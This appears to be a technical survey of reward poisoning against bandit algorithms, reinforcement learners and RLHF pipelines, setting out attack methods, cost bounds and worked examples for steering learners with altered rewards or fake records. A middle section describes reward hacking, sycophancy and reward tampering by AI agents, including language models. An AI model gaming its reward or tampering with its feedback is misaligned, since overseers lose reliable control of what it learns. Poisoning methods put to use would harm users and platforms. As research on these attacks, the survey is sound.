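# Reward poisoning and adversarial manipulation of a learning agent's feedback

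## Feedback channels, attackers and how damage is measured

In reward poisoning, a third party deliberately alters the rewards that a learning system trains on. The system, usually called a learner or an agent, tries something, receives a signal of how well it went, and shifts towards whatever scored best. The signal may be a number, a person's choice between two answers, or a thumbs-up. The feedback channel is the route by which the signal reaches the learner. Someone who can write to that channel can alter what the system learns without changing its code.

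A news site gives the simplest case. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) described an algorithm that chose which article each visitor to the Yahoo front page should see. A click counted as a reward of 1 and no click as 0, so the article with the highest expected reward was the one with the highest click rate. On a log of more than 33 million events, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored who the visitor was. According to *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), the site logged two kinds of event, visits and story clicks. Suppose someone deletes half of the click events for one story. Its measured click rate halves, so the algorithm, working as designed, shows it less often, and readers stop seeing an article they would have liked.

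The deletion is hypothetical, but ordinary engineering creates the opportunity for it. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar system that ran on Microsoft's news site MSN. It explains that in most applications the reward arrives seconds to days after the decision, often through a separate subsystem, and software must then match it to the decision that earned it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) identifies this matching step as a possible point of attack. An attacker may not need access to the logs. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a form of click fraud in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up one advertisement but never clicks on it, so that the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad replaces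 it.

### From feedback to behaviour

The news site is an example of a bandit, a learning problem named after the slot machine. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, sees only that arm's reward, and updates the arm's running average. It learns nothing about the other arms, so it has to use some rounds to explore. One simple rule, ε-greedy, picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best average so far. Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add to each average a margin that shrinks as the arm collects more trials, then pick the arm with the highest total, which favors arms with few trials. The missing information helps an attacker, because once a few false records have lowered an arm's average, the learner rarely picks that arm and so rarely collects the true rewards that would correct the average.

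Driving a car or playing a game takes many steps, and each step changes the situation for the next one. The standard model here is the Markov decision process. The agent finds itself in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the self-driving example that Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, use throughout, the state includes the positions of the cars and the colour of the traffic lights, and the reward is positive when the car gets closer to its destination and negative when it hits something. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards,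 with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Under the best policy,

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The agent behaves optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

The formula also lets a false reward affect earlier decisions. Suppose turning left at a junction gives no immediate reward but leads to a road with a reward of 1, while turning right gives an immediate reward of 0.4 and ends the trip. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 0.9 and 0.4, so the agent turns left. If an attacker lowers the later reward from 1 to 0.4, the Q-value of turning left drops to 0.36 and the agent turns right, even though the attacker didn't change the rewards at the junction itself.

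Nobody can write a formula that scores every possible answer from a language model, so developers ask people to compare answers instead. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. Many such records make up the preference data.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from these records to give each answer a score. In the common formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%.
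3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy update shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

Because the scores generalise, a false label in the first step can affect answers to prompts that no labeller saw. Two later methods don't use a separate reward model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) doesn't need pairs. It raises the probability of answers with a thumbs-up and lowers the probability of answers with a thumbs-down.

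### What the attacker sees, changes and wants

A result about one attacker may mean little for another, so any claim about poisoning has to describe the threat, usually starting with what the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows nothing, and grey-box in between. They concede that the white-box setting is often unrealistic but defend it as a way for designers to test the worst case. The attacker in Jun and colleagues' model does not know how good each arm is and has to estimate it from the rewards it observes. They point out that the attack would be trivial if the attacker already knew. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove their results for an attacker who knows the whole environment, and rely mainly on experiments for one who must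 first estimate it.

Adversaries also differ in when they act. In the corruption model, the adversary must alter the rewards before seeing which arm the learner picks. In the attack model, the adversary sees the pick first, which makes it stronger. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) stress this distinction in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Lykouris and colleagues use click fraud to motivate the corruption model, but a bot that decides whether to click after the ad appears has already seen the learner's pick, so it fits the attack model.

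Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets: the environment, the agent's observations, its rewards, its actions and its policy. Reward poisoning changes only the rewards. With preference data, attackers may control different parts of a record. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) concerns an attacker who reverses the preference labels on existing pairs, as a paid labeller might. Someone who contributes whole records can also write the prompt and the answers, while an ordinary chatbot user may only be able to write prompts and rate answers.

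What counts as success depends on the attacker's aim. Some attackers want the agent to learn a particular behaviour, called a target policy, such as always showing story B. Others want only to reduce the agent's reward and do not care how it fails. Still others want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Demontis and colleagues imagine a car that drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. They distinguish this from an attack that makes the car go astray whenever a yellow car crosses its path, because that attacker needs access only to the training data and can wait for yellow cars to turn up. In both cases the agent appears to work normally in most tests.

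The table compares four of the models to show how little two "reward attacks" may have in common. The last row covers *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), where a trained model adapts to a new task from its recent interactions and the attacker corrupts the rewards during that adaptation.

| Work | What the attacker sees | When the attacker acts | How the work counts corruption | Aim |
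|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | The pick and its reward, but not the arms' true averages | After the pick | Sum of all changes | A target arm |
| Lykouris and colleagues | All arms' rewards and the learner's probabilities, but not the pick | Before the pick | Largest change to any arm in each round, summed | Any; the learner must limit its regret |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | The whole environment, and every state, action and reward | After the action | Sum of changes over all steps of all episodes | A target policy |
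| *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* | The state, the action and the true reward | After the action | Share of timesteps, with a soft limit on the attacker's spending | Lower reward in general |

Comparison feedback has no natural unit of change, so researchers often count flipped labels. Flipping 100 labels gives a poisoning rate of 1% in a dataset of 10,000 labels, but 0.01% in a dataset of a million. A bigger dataset protects the learner if damage depends on the poisoning rate, but not if it depends on the number of flipped labels.

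### Regret and budget over five rounds

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best option. The budget, C, is the total amount by which the attacker changes the feedback.

Suppose the news site rewards its algorithm with the fraction of an article that the visitor reads, and every visitor reads 0.8 of story A and 0.5 of story B. The algorithm shows each story once, then always shows the one with the higher recorded average. An attacker who wants B on the front page records A's first reward as 0.3 instead of 0.8.

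| Round | Story shown | True reward | Recorded reward | Size of the change | True reward of story A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

The attacker used C = 0.5, and the learner's regret is 4.0 − 2.8 = 1.2. Without the attack, the learner would have shown A, B, A, A, A, for a regret of 0.3. This learner never tries A again, so it will lose 0.3 in every later round. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero. To achieve that, it has to keep trying A occasionally, and the attacker has to corrupt the feedback again each time.

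If the attacker instead lowers A's score to 0.3 in all five rounds without waiting for the picks, the learner sees the same numbers and does the same thing. But the corruption model adds up the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner picked that arm, which gives a total of 2.5. The two budgets are therefore different quantities, and a bound in terms of one does not translate directly into a bound in terms of the other.

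The definition of regret also varies between papers. Wang and colleagues compute regret on the true rewards. Lykouris and colleagues compute it on the altered ones, and *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) mentions that choice as an alternative to its own. With A lowered in all five rounds, the altered totals are 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and the learner collected 2.3, so its regret is only 0.2. The right figure depends on whether the alteration changed what the person actually experienced. A forged log entry leaves the reader's experience untouched, so regret should be computed on the true rewards. If building work next door spoils dinner at a restaurant, an example from Lykouris and colleagues, the altered reward is what the diner actually got. In the corruption model the two figures can differ by at most 2C, because each total moves by no more than C, so the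 choice rarely changes the form of a theorem whose bound already grows in proportion to C.

Many theorems also bound pseudo-regret, an expected version of regret, rather than the regret of a single run. Lykouris and colleagues consider this a weaker guarantee because lucky runs can offset very bad ones in the average.

### Poisoning, noise, reward hacking and reward tampering

A news site's recommendation algorithm may suddenly favour a poor story for several reasons. A rival may have forged clicks, which is poisoning. The logging software may have a bug. The story may have a misleading headline that people click on, in which case the algorithm has exploited a weakness in clicks as a measure of quality. The algorithm may also have changed the click log itself, which is far-fetched for a news recommender but less so for an agent with access to its own servers.

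Random noise largely averages out as data accumulates, while a poisoner picks the records that matter most and pushes them all in the same direction. Some honest errors are also systematic. Agarwal and colleagues report that MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story in place and overrode the algorithm, and that typical systems record only the override, so the log misstates what the algorithm had chosen. They add that the learning theory "simply assumes correct data is provided as input". A guarantee that depends only on C covers both editorial overrides and deliberate forgery, because the formula does not include intent. Intent still matters when engineers fix the log, because an attacker may adapt to the fix and an editor will not.

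Reward hacking does not require a third party. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The paper distinguishes flawed scoring rules from environments with bugs or missing constraints, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. There are many cases in current language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a report of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in OpenAI's chat models. If raters sincerely prefer flattery, a model that learns to flatter has hacked its reward. It would be reward poisoning if a group of people agreed to upvote flattery so that the model would learn it, even though the ratings could be identical in both cases.

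In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. In their running example, an agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. It is meant to push diamonds into the area, but it could tamper with its reward by rewriting the scoring function. They also describe feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the human feedback that trains its reward function. At the time, they thought agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites a controlled experiment from 2024 that produced such tampering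 in language models under constructed conditions.

Papers classify tampering differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats it as one kind of reward hacking, alongside "gaming" a badly specified reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups it with rewriting tests, as an exploit of the agent's environment. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming, and their convention is more useful for security because it separates cases by who changed the feedback. A third party changes it in poisoning, the agent changes it in tampering, and nobody changes it when an agent games a bad reward.

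### What proofs, experiments and field observation can establish

Unlike an experiment, a proof covers every attacker, or every learner, that fits its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It guarantees nothing when those assumptions fail. For example, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test for which targets an attacker can force with limited changes to the rewards, when rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. The test's predictions held up when they applied it to simplified linear versions of more realistic tasks, but they state that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, which is often non-linear.

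In an experiment, a successful attack on a real training procedure proves that the procedure is vulnerable, regardless of the theoretical assumptions. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one may exist. Demontis and colleagues say that white-box tests give an empirical upper bound on the damage, but this is true only to the extent that the tested attack was close to the strongest possible.

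Only field observation can show that people attempt these attacks and by what means, but it is a poor way to measure them. Calculating regret requires the true rewards, and calculating the budget requires the difference between the true and recorded rewards, but the operator of a deployed system has only the recorded ones. Operators can seldom tell from logs what the motive was. Cases are also scarce because companies typically don't publish them, as Agarwal and colleagues mention in a footnote about failures in systems like theirs.

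## Proofs that small reward changes can steer a bandit algorithm

A no-regret learner keeps returning to the arms that an attacker wants it to avoid, so the total amount by which the attacker must change rewards depends on how often the learner returns. Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can make two standard algorithms return so rarely that this total grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

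The attacker intercepts each reward and may subtract any amount from it before the learner sees it. Both the attacker and the learner know σ, a measure of how widely rewards scatter around the arms' true means, but neither knows the means. The target arm is not the best one, and the attack succeeds if the share of rounds spent on other arms goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

### The oracle attack

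The simplest version, which Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack, assumes that the attacker knows each arm's true mean reward. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker reduces the reward by the amount by which that arm's mean exceeds the target's, plus a small margin. This makes the arm's mean appear to be just below the target's. The attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

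To the learner, this looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm, and it solves that problem correctly. Many standard algorithms have regret of order log T over T rounds. In the altered problem, every pull of a rival arm adds at least the margin to the regret, so the number of such pulls can't grow faster than log T. The attacker changes rewards only on those pulls, so the expected total change is of order log T times the sum of the reductions. As T grows from a thousand to a billion, log T only triples.

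The attack requires little total change to the rewards because the learner is efficient. If the learner kept choosing arms at random, the attacker would end up altering rewards in a fixed share of all rounds without changing the learner's choices.

An attacker could instead raise the target arm's rewards until it looked like the best arm. But the attacker would then have to change the reward every time the learner pulled the target, which in a successful attack is almost every round. If the target's mean reward is 0, its rival's is 1, and there are ten million rounds, adding slightly more than 1 to each of the target's rewards requires a total change of about ten million. In simulations by Jun and colleagues, the total change grew in proportion to the number of rounds, T, when the attacker raised the target's rewards, but in proportion to log T when the attacker lowered its rival's.

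An attacker who doesn't know the gaps can subtract the same fixed amount from every rival's rewards, but this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap. Suppose the target arm has a mean of 0, its rival has a mean of 1, and the attacker subtracts 0.8. The rival still appears to have a mean of 0.2, so the learner keeps pulling it, and the attacker subtracts 0.8 in nearly every round without steering the learner to the target. In a 10,000-round simulation of this case, subtracting 1.2 made the learner pull the target almost every time. A very large fixed reduction would be safe, but the attacker would subtract more than necessary from every rival with a small gap.

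### Attacking without knowing the true means

An attacker who doesn't know the means still sees the true rewards, and can keep a true running average for each arm alongside the altered one that the learner calculates. The remaining uncertainty is how far a running average may lie from the mean. For K arms and a failure probability δ that the attacker is willing to accept, the bound is

β(N) = √[ (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ) ],

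where N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true running average stays within β(N) of its mean in every round. For two arms with σ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, β is 0.31 after one pull and 0.05 after a hundred.

In ε-greedy, the probability of a random pull typically shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. The attacker can't influence the random pulls. When one lands on a rival, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to bring the rival's recorded average down to the target's average minus 2β, where β is calculated from the target's pull count. The margin is 2β because the target's average may be as much as β above its true mean now and may later fall to β below it. The target stays ahead even then, so the learner pulls it whenever it doesn't explore.

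A learner that explores at a rate of 1/t makes about log T exploratory pulls over T rounds. The attacker's total change to the rewards is then of order log T times the sum of the gaps, plus a noise term that grows with √(log T), ignoring factors of log log T. In one simulation with a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, and in 6 without the attack.

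UCB doesn't explore at random. In round t it ranks the arms by

average + 3σ · √(log t / N).

The second term, the exploration bonus, creeps up while the learner neglects an arm, so a neglected arm eventually gets another try. To delay that, the attacker pushes the rival's recorded average lower still, to the target's average minus 2β minus an extra margin Δ₀. The learner can then return to the rival only if the rival's bonus exceeds Δ₀, which requires N to be below 9σ² · log t / Δ₀². From this, Jun and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner pulls each rival at most

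2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · log T

times. A wider margin means fewer pulls but a larger reduction for each of them. The bound on the cost is this number of pulls times the gap plus Δ₀, summed over the rivals, with a further term for noise.

### Two arms over ten million rounds

For two arms with means of 1 and 0, σ = 0.1, a margin Δ₀ of 0.5 and T = 10,000,000, log T is 16.1 and the coefficient 9σ²/Δ₀² is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The leading term gives at most 0.36 × 16.1 = 5.8, or about 6, pulls of the better arm. Each pull requires a reward reduction of about 1 + 0.5, so the total is 5.8 × 1.5 = 8.7, or about 9 units of altered reward. With δ = 5%, the theorem's remaining terms raise the bounds to 7.8 pulls and 16.4 units.

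These are upper bounds, and the attack can succeed with much smaller changes to the rewards. Suppose the better arm's rewards all happen to be exactly 1 and the other arm's exactly 0. The learner pulls each arm once, and the attacker leaves those two rewards alone. In round 3 the bonuses are equal, so the learner pulls the better arm again. The attacker now needs that arm's average to fall to 0 − 0.625 − 0.5 = −1.125. Its first recorded reward was 1, so the attacker has to lower the second by 4.25, from 1 to −3.25. After that, the better arm's bonus would need more than a trillion rounds to make up for such a low average. With that single change, the learner pulls the better arm only twice in ten million rounds and loses almost ten million units of reward.

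Jun and colleagues got a very similar result when they simulated the attack on UCB with noisy rewards. Over ten million rounds, the learner pulled the target arm 9,999,998 times, compared with 156 times without the attack. The attack changed the rewards by a large amount near the start, after which the total change grew slowly.

### Unknown algorithms and the minimum cost

Jun and colleagues' attacks each exploit the rule of a particular algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, introduced an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. Whenever the learner pulls a rival arm, the attacker reduces the reward by the estimated gap between that arm and the target, plus a margin for estimation error, β, for each of the two arms. The attacker estimates the gap from running averages of the true rewards. The total reduction is very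 unlikely to be smaller than the real gap, so the target looks best under any algorithm. The β terms shrink as pulls accumulate, bringing the reduction closer to the real gap, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a fixed amount that might be too small or larger than necessary.

Liu and Shroff prove that this attack works on any algorithm whose regret over T rounds is of order log T with high probability, and that the total change to the rewards is also of order log T. The attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm, but must change the rewards more as a result. In two-arm simulations over 100,000 rounds, the total change was slightly larger than with Jun and colleagues' attack against ε-greedy and much larger against UCB.

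They describe the theorem as the first proof that no robust bandit algorithm can be immune to an attacker who adapts to the learner's choices. That description is broader than the theorem, which covers only learners with very low regret when no one tampers with the rewards, and only attackers who can change the rewards by a total of about log T.

 

A learner that expects attacks can protect itself by accepting more regret when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues designed algorithms for this kind of attacker, with regret bounds that grow with C. The theorem also treats each arm's reward as separate from the others. In linear bandits, where arms share features, an attacker can't always force the learner to choose the target arm with a small total change to the rewards.

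Liu and Shroff also studied attacks on stored data. If a news site updates its algorithm overnight, an attacker can edit the whole day's log before the update. For ε-greedy and UCB, finding the smallest edit that makes the algorithm pick the target next is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. They found a similar method for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm based on the data so far and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 logged rounds, every attack succeeded. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

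*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) examines how small an attacker's total change to the rewards can be. Jun and colleagues had shown that an attacker who knows T in advance can reduce the total change needed against UCB to order √(log T). They left open whether an attacker without that knowledge could also beat the oracle attack. Zuo's attack does so by widening the margin by 10% each time the learner returns to a rival. The learner then returns only about log log T times, and the total change is again of order √(log T). At ten million rounds, √(log T) is 4.0, while log T is 16.1.

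Zuo also proved that no attack on UCB can do substantially better. Suppose the learner has pulled a rival N times. To keep it from returning near the end, the attacker must hold the rival's average below the target's by roughly its bonus, 3σ√(log T / N). Lowering the average of N rewards by that much plus the gap costs

N · gap + 3σ · √(N · log T),

which is smallest when N is 1. The cost must therefore be at least of order gap + σ√(log T). For a defender this is a very low floor. With the constants in Zuo's proof, it comes to about 1.2 units in the two-arm example.

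Against ε-greedy the minimum is higher, of order log T times the gap, because the algorithm explores at random regardless of the recorded averages and so keeps producing true rewards from the rival that the attacker must cancel. Randomness alone does not raise the minimum this much. Zuo suggested that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms, but the final version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), extends the √(log T) attack to Thompson sampling, which is also randomised.

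### When rewards have a fixed range

The attack that steered UCB with a small total change in rewards needed a recorded reward of −3.25 from an arm whose actual reward was 1. A site that records clicks as 0 or 1 could not store that number, or would reject it. Jun and colleagues acknowledged that bounded rewards require a new analysis. The attack is hardest when the target arm's mean is near the bottom of the allowed range, because the attacker then has little room to push the other arms' means below it.

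Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, study learners that make no assumptions about how rewards are generated. The attacker must keep every altered reward between 0 and 1, and knows only how fast the learner's regret grows over T rounds, as T^a with a between ½ and 1. The attacker sets the reward of every arm except the target to the minimum. If the target's reward always exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed amount, the total change to rewards is of order T^a. Otherwise, the attacker also has to raise the target's reward, which means altering rewards in almost every round. Ma and Zhou keep the total change below order T by raising the target's reward by a small amount that shrinks over time.

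The total change to the rewards in this general case is of order T^((1+a)/2), and provably no attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm can improve on that rate. For Exp3, the classic algorithm of this type, a is ½, so the total grows as T^(3/4). At ten million rounds that is about 178,000 before constants, which is still small relative to the number of rounds but far more than 16.

Ma and Zhou also show why low regret may not protect against a seller who wants to promote a product. If the seller's product has a reward only 1/√T lower than another's, showing it in all T rounds adds only √T to the regret, which a no-regret guarantee allows.

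### Fake records in place of altered ones

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who can only add fake records, each with a reward in the valid range. The model is based on the observation that a rival restaurant can't change the ratings real diners submit to a recommendation app, but can register fake accounts. Those accounts can rate any restaurant, including ones the app didn't recommend to them.

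Against UCB, the attacker waits until the learner has pulled a rival a set number of times, then adds enough minimum ratings to drag the rival's average below a cautious estimate of the target's. The rival then has so many records that its bonus stays too small for the learner to pull it again before round T. The attack needs on the order of log T fake records. A second version spreads the records over small batches with pauses between them, for platforms that flag sudden bursts of bad reviews, and needs the same order of fake records.

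Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on ten films from the MovieLens ratings data, with rewards of 0 or 1 and the least popular film as the target. After a million rounds, the learner had picked that film 99.68% of the time. When they inserted the same number of fake records at random times instead of times chosen by the attacker, it picked the film 0.02% of the time.

The theorem behind the attack requires the lowest possible reward to lie well below the target's mean. In the MovieLens test, the required distance is about 5.7, but rewards span a range of only 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the experiment. The paper also gives a looser condition that must hold only at the moment of injection and gets easier to meet as the learner gathers data on the target.

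Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study a further restricted attacker, who can plant fake records in the log of past interactions that many systems start from but can do nothing after launch. If the target's mean reward is well above the minimum, the attacker needs on the order of K · log T fake records. As the mean approaches the minimum, the number needed rises to the order of T^(2/3) · (K · log T)^(1/3). A matching lower bound shows that any attack that keeps UCB on the target in every round needs a number on that order.

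In this harder case the attacker has to promote the target as well as suppress its rivals. Let ρ be how far above the minimum the attacker raises the target's average. Genuine low ratings keep arriving after launch and dilute the fake praise, so the number of favourable records needed is proportional to T · ρ. The number of unfavourable records needed to keep the rivals below the target's new average is proportional to log T / ρ². The total is smallest when there are twice as many favourable records as unfavourable ones, so two thirds of the fake records praise the target. Jun and colleagues' advice to lower the rivals and leave the target alone depended on being able to lower them without limit. The paper notes that its result is closer to what sellers do when they buy five-star reviews for their own products.

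For ten arms, rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the paper's formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or 12% of the total. The share falls to about 6% at ten million rounds. So even when the number of fake records grows more slowly than the number of rounds, an attack can still need enough of them that a platform might notice. In a test with the film *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, the attack made UCB pick the film in every round after launch. Under a simpler attack that only suppressed rivals, the learner still picked other films nearly half the time over a million rounds.

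These newer attackers have less control over the learner's data than Jun and colleagues' attacker, but they still have access to a lot of information. The 2025 attack uses each arm's current average and pull count. The 2026 attacker sees the whole genuine log and knows the learner's algorithm and the number of rounds. A restaurant's rival can look up public ratings but would have trouble finding out how often the app had recommended each place. Randomly timed records failed, which suggests that such information matters.

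Honest feedback that the learner didn't ask for also makes the attack harder. If diners keep rating a suppressed restaurant they found on their own, their ratings dilute the fake ones. If such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the amount of fake feedback the attacker needs may grow in proportion to T. Both papers by Zeng and colleagues also assume a learner that accepts every record without checking it. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) examines a learner that runs a detection test on its rewards. The paper's attack evades the test but succeeds only under specific conditions on the arms and on the reward of the first arm the learner pulls.

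## Proofs about which policies an attacker can force on a multi-step agent

When an action affects what happens next, an attacker has to consider more than that action's immediate reward. In a bandit, the oracle attack only had to bring each rival arm's mean just below the target's. An agent in a Markov decision process instead compares Q-values, which also include later rewards. At the junction, turning left had a Q-value of 0.9 and turning right had 0.4. An attacker who wants the car to turn right can either take more than 0.5 off the reward for turning left or lower the reward that comes one step after it.

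In larger problems, the reward changes interact. Lowering the reward in one state also lowers the Q-value of every action that leads there, including actions the attacker wants the agent to take. The attack works only if the altered rewards give the target policy's action the highest Q-value in every state the policy visits.

### Editing a stored dataset

The simplest learner to analyse trains once on a fixed log. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study one that estimates from the log where each action leads, averages the rewards recorded for each action in each state, and then calculates the best policy for that model. The attacker sees the whole log, knows how the learner works, and can edit the rewards but nothing else. The cheapest attack makes the smallest change to the recorded rewards that satisfies three conditions:

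- R(s, a) = the average edited reward for action a in state s
- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · expected value of Q(s′, target action in s′)
- Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every other action a

The formula for R is the one the learner uses. The formula for Q normally takes the maximum over the next actions, but the attacker can use the target action's value instead, because the inequality makes that action the best in every state. All the conditions are then linear, so a standard solver can find the smallest edit. The margin ε prevents ties between the target action and the others.

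Ma and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution for every target policy. The attacker can choose any table of Q-values in which the target action has the highest value in each state, use the formula for Q to calculate the rewards that produce it, and edit the recorded rewards until their averages match. This always works because rewards can take any value and each action in each state has its own average.

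Ma and colleagues' smallest example has two states and two actions. Staying put earns 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying forever is worth 10, and moving once before staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the agent to move at every step, with moving worth at least 1 more than staying, and the log holds one record for each of the four state-action pairs. The smallest edit that achieves this swaps the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. The size of this edit, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 2. Ma and colleagues also give bounds on this size that the attacker can calculate before solving for the edit, and here they are 0.1 and 3.8.

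If the attacker's changes to the rewards are simply added up, the bound on their total grows in proportion to the number of records, because the attacker has to shift averages that already contain all the data. An attacker who acts during learning can keep the total much smaller by discouraging the learner from collecting data that works against the attack.

Ma and colleagues also attack a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Its action is always a linear function of the state, but some linear functions are not optimal for any quadratic cost. The attacker cannot force the regulator to adopt one of these, however much it alters the feedback. A learner's built-in assumptions can therefore make some target policies impossible to force.

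### Poisoning rewards or transitions during learning

In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze let the attacker change either the rewards or the transitions, so the attacker can discourage an action by lowering its reward or by making it lead to a worse state. They study an agent that plans in an already altered environment and an agent that learns from altered feedback as it goes. For both, they prove lower and upper bounds on the attacker's cost and conclude that the attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions. An earlier version, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), contrasts this with reward shaping, a benign technique that changes rewards to speed up learning but leaves the best policy unchanged.

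In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) derive from these results that the attacker's total change to the rewards is of order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the learner's regret grows as slowly as possible. They list a guarantee for attacks on transitions only under further conditions on the environment.

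Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the environment. In contrast, *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm but can attack a sequence of learners. The paper's attack, U2, is provably close to the best attack possible with full knowledge. Rangi and colleagues put its total attack cost at order T · log L + L · √T for L learners and T rounds. With a million rounds and 100 learners, and ignoring constants, that is about 46,000 per learner from T · log L and 1,000 from L · √T. The attacker's lack of knowledge therefore adds a lot to the attack cost per learner unless there are many learners.

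### Limits on the change at each step

A cap on each change to the rewards protects an agent differently from a cap on the total change. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) examines an attacker who may change each reward by at most Δ, as often as needed. The victim uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state.

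A false reward of Δ at every step adds up to at most Δ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that every entry in the table eventually stays within that distance of its true value. If the best action leads by more than 2Δ/(1 − γ) in every state, the agent still learns the right policy. A similar argument protects against a particular target. Let g be the largest gap in true Q-value between the best action and the target action, over the states where the attacker wants a worse action than the agent would choose. Then

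- the attack must fail in the long run if Δ < (1 − γ) · g/2
- an attack exists if Δ > (1 + γ) · g/2.

With γ = 0.9, the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one, and the theorems do not settle what happens between them.

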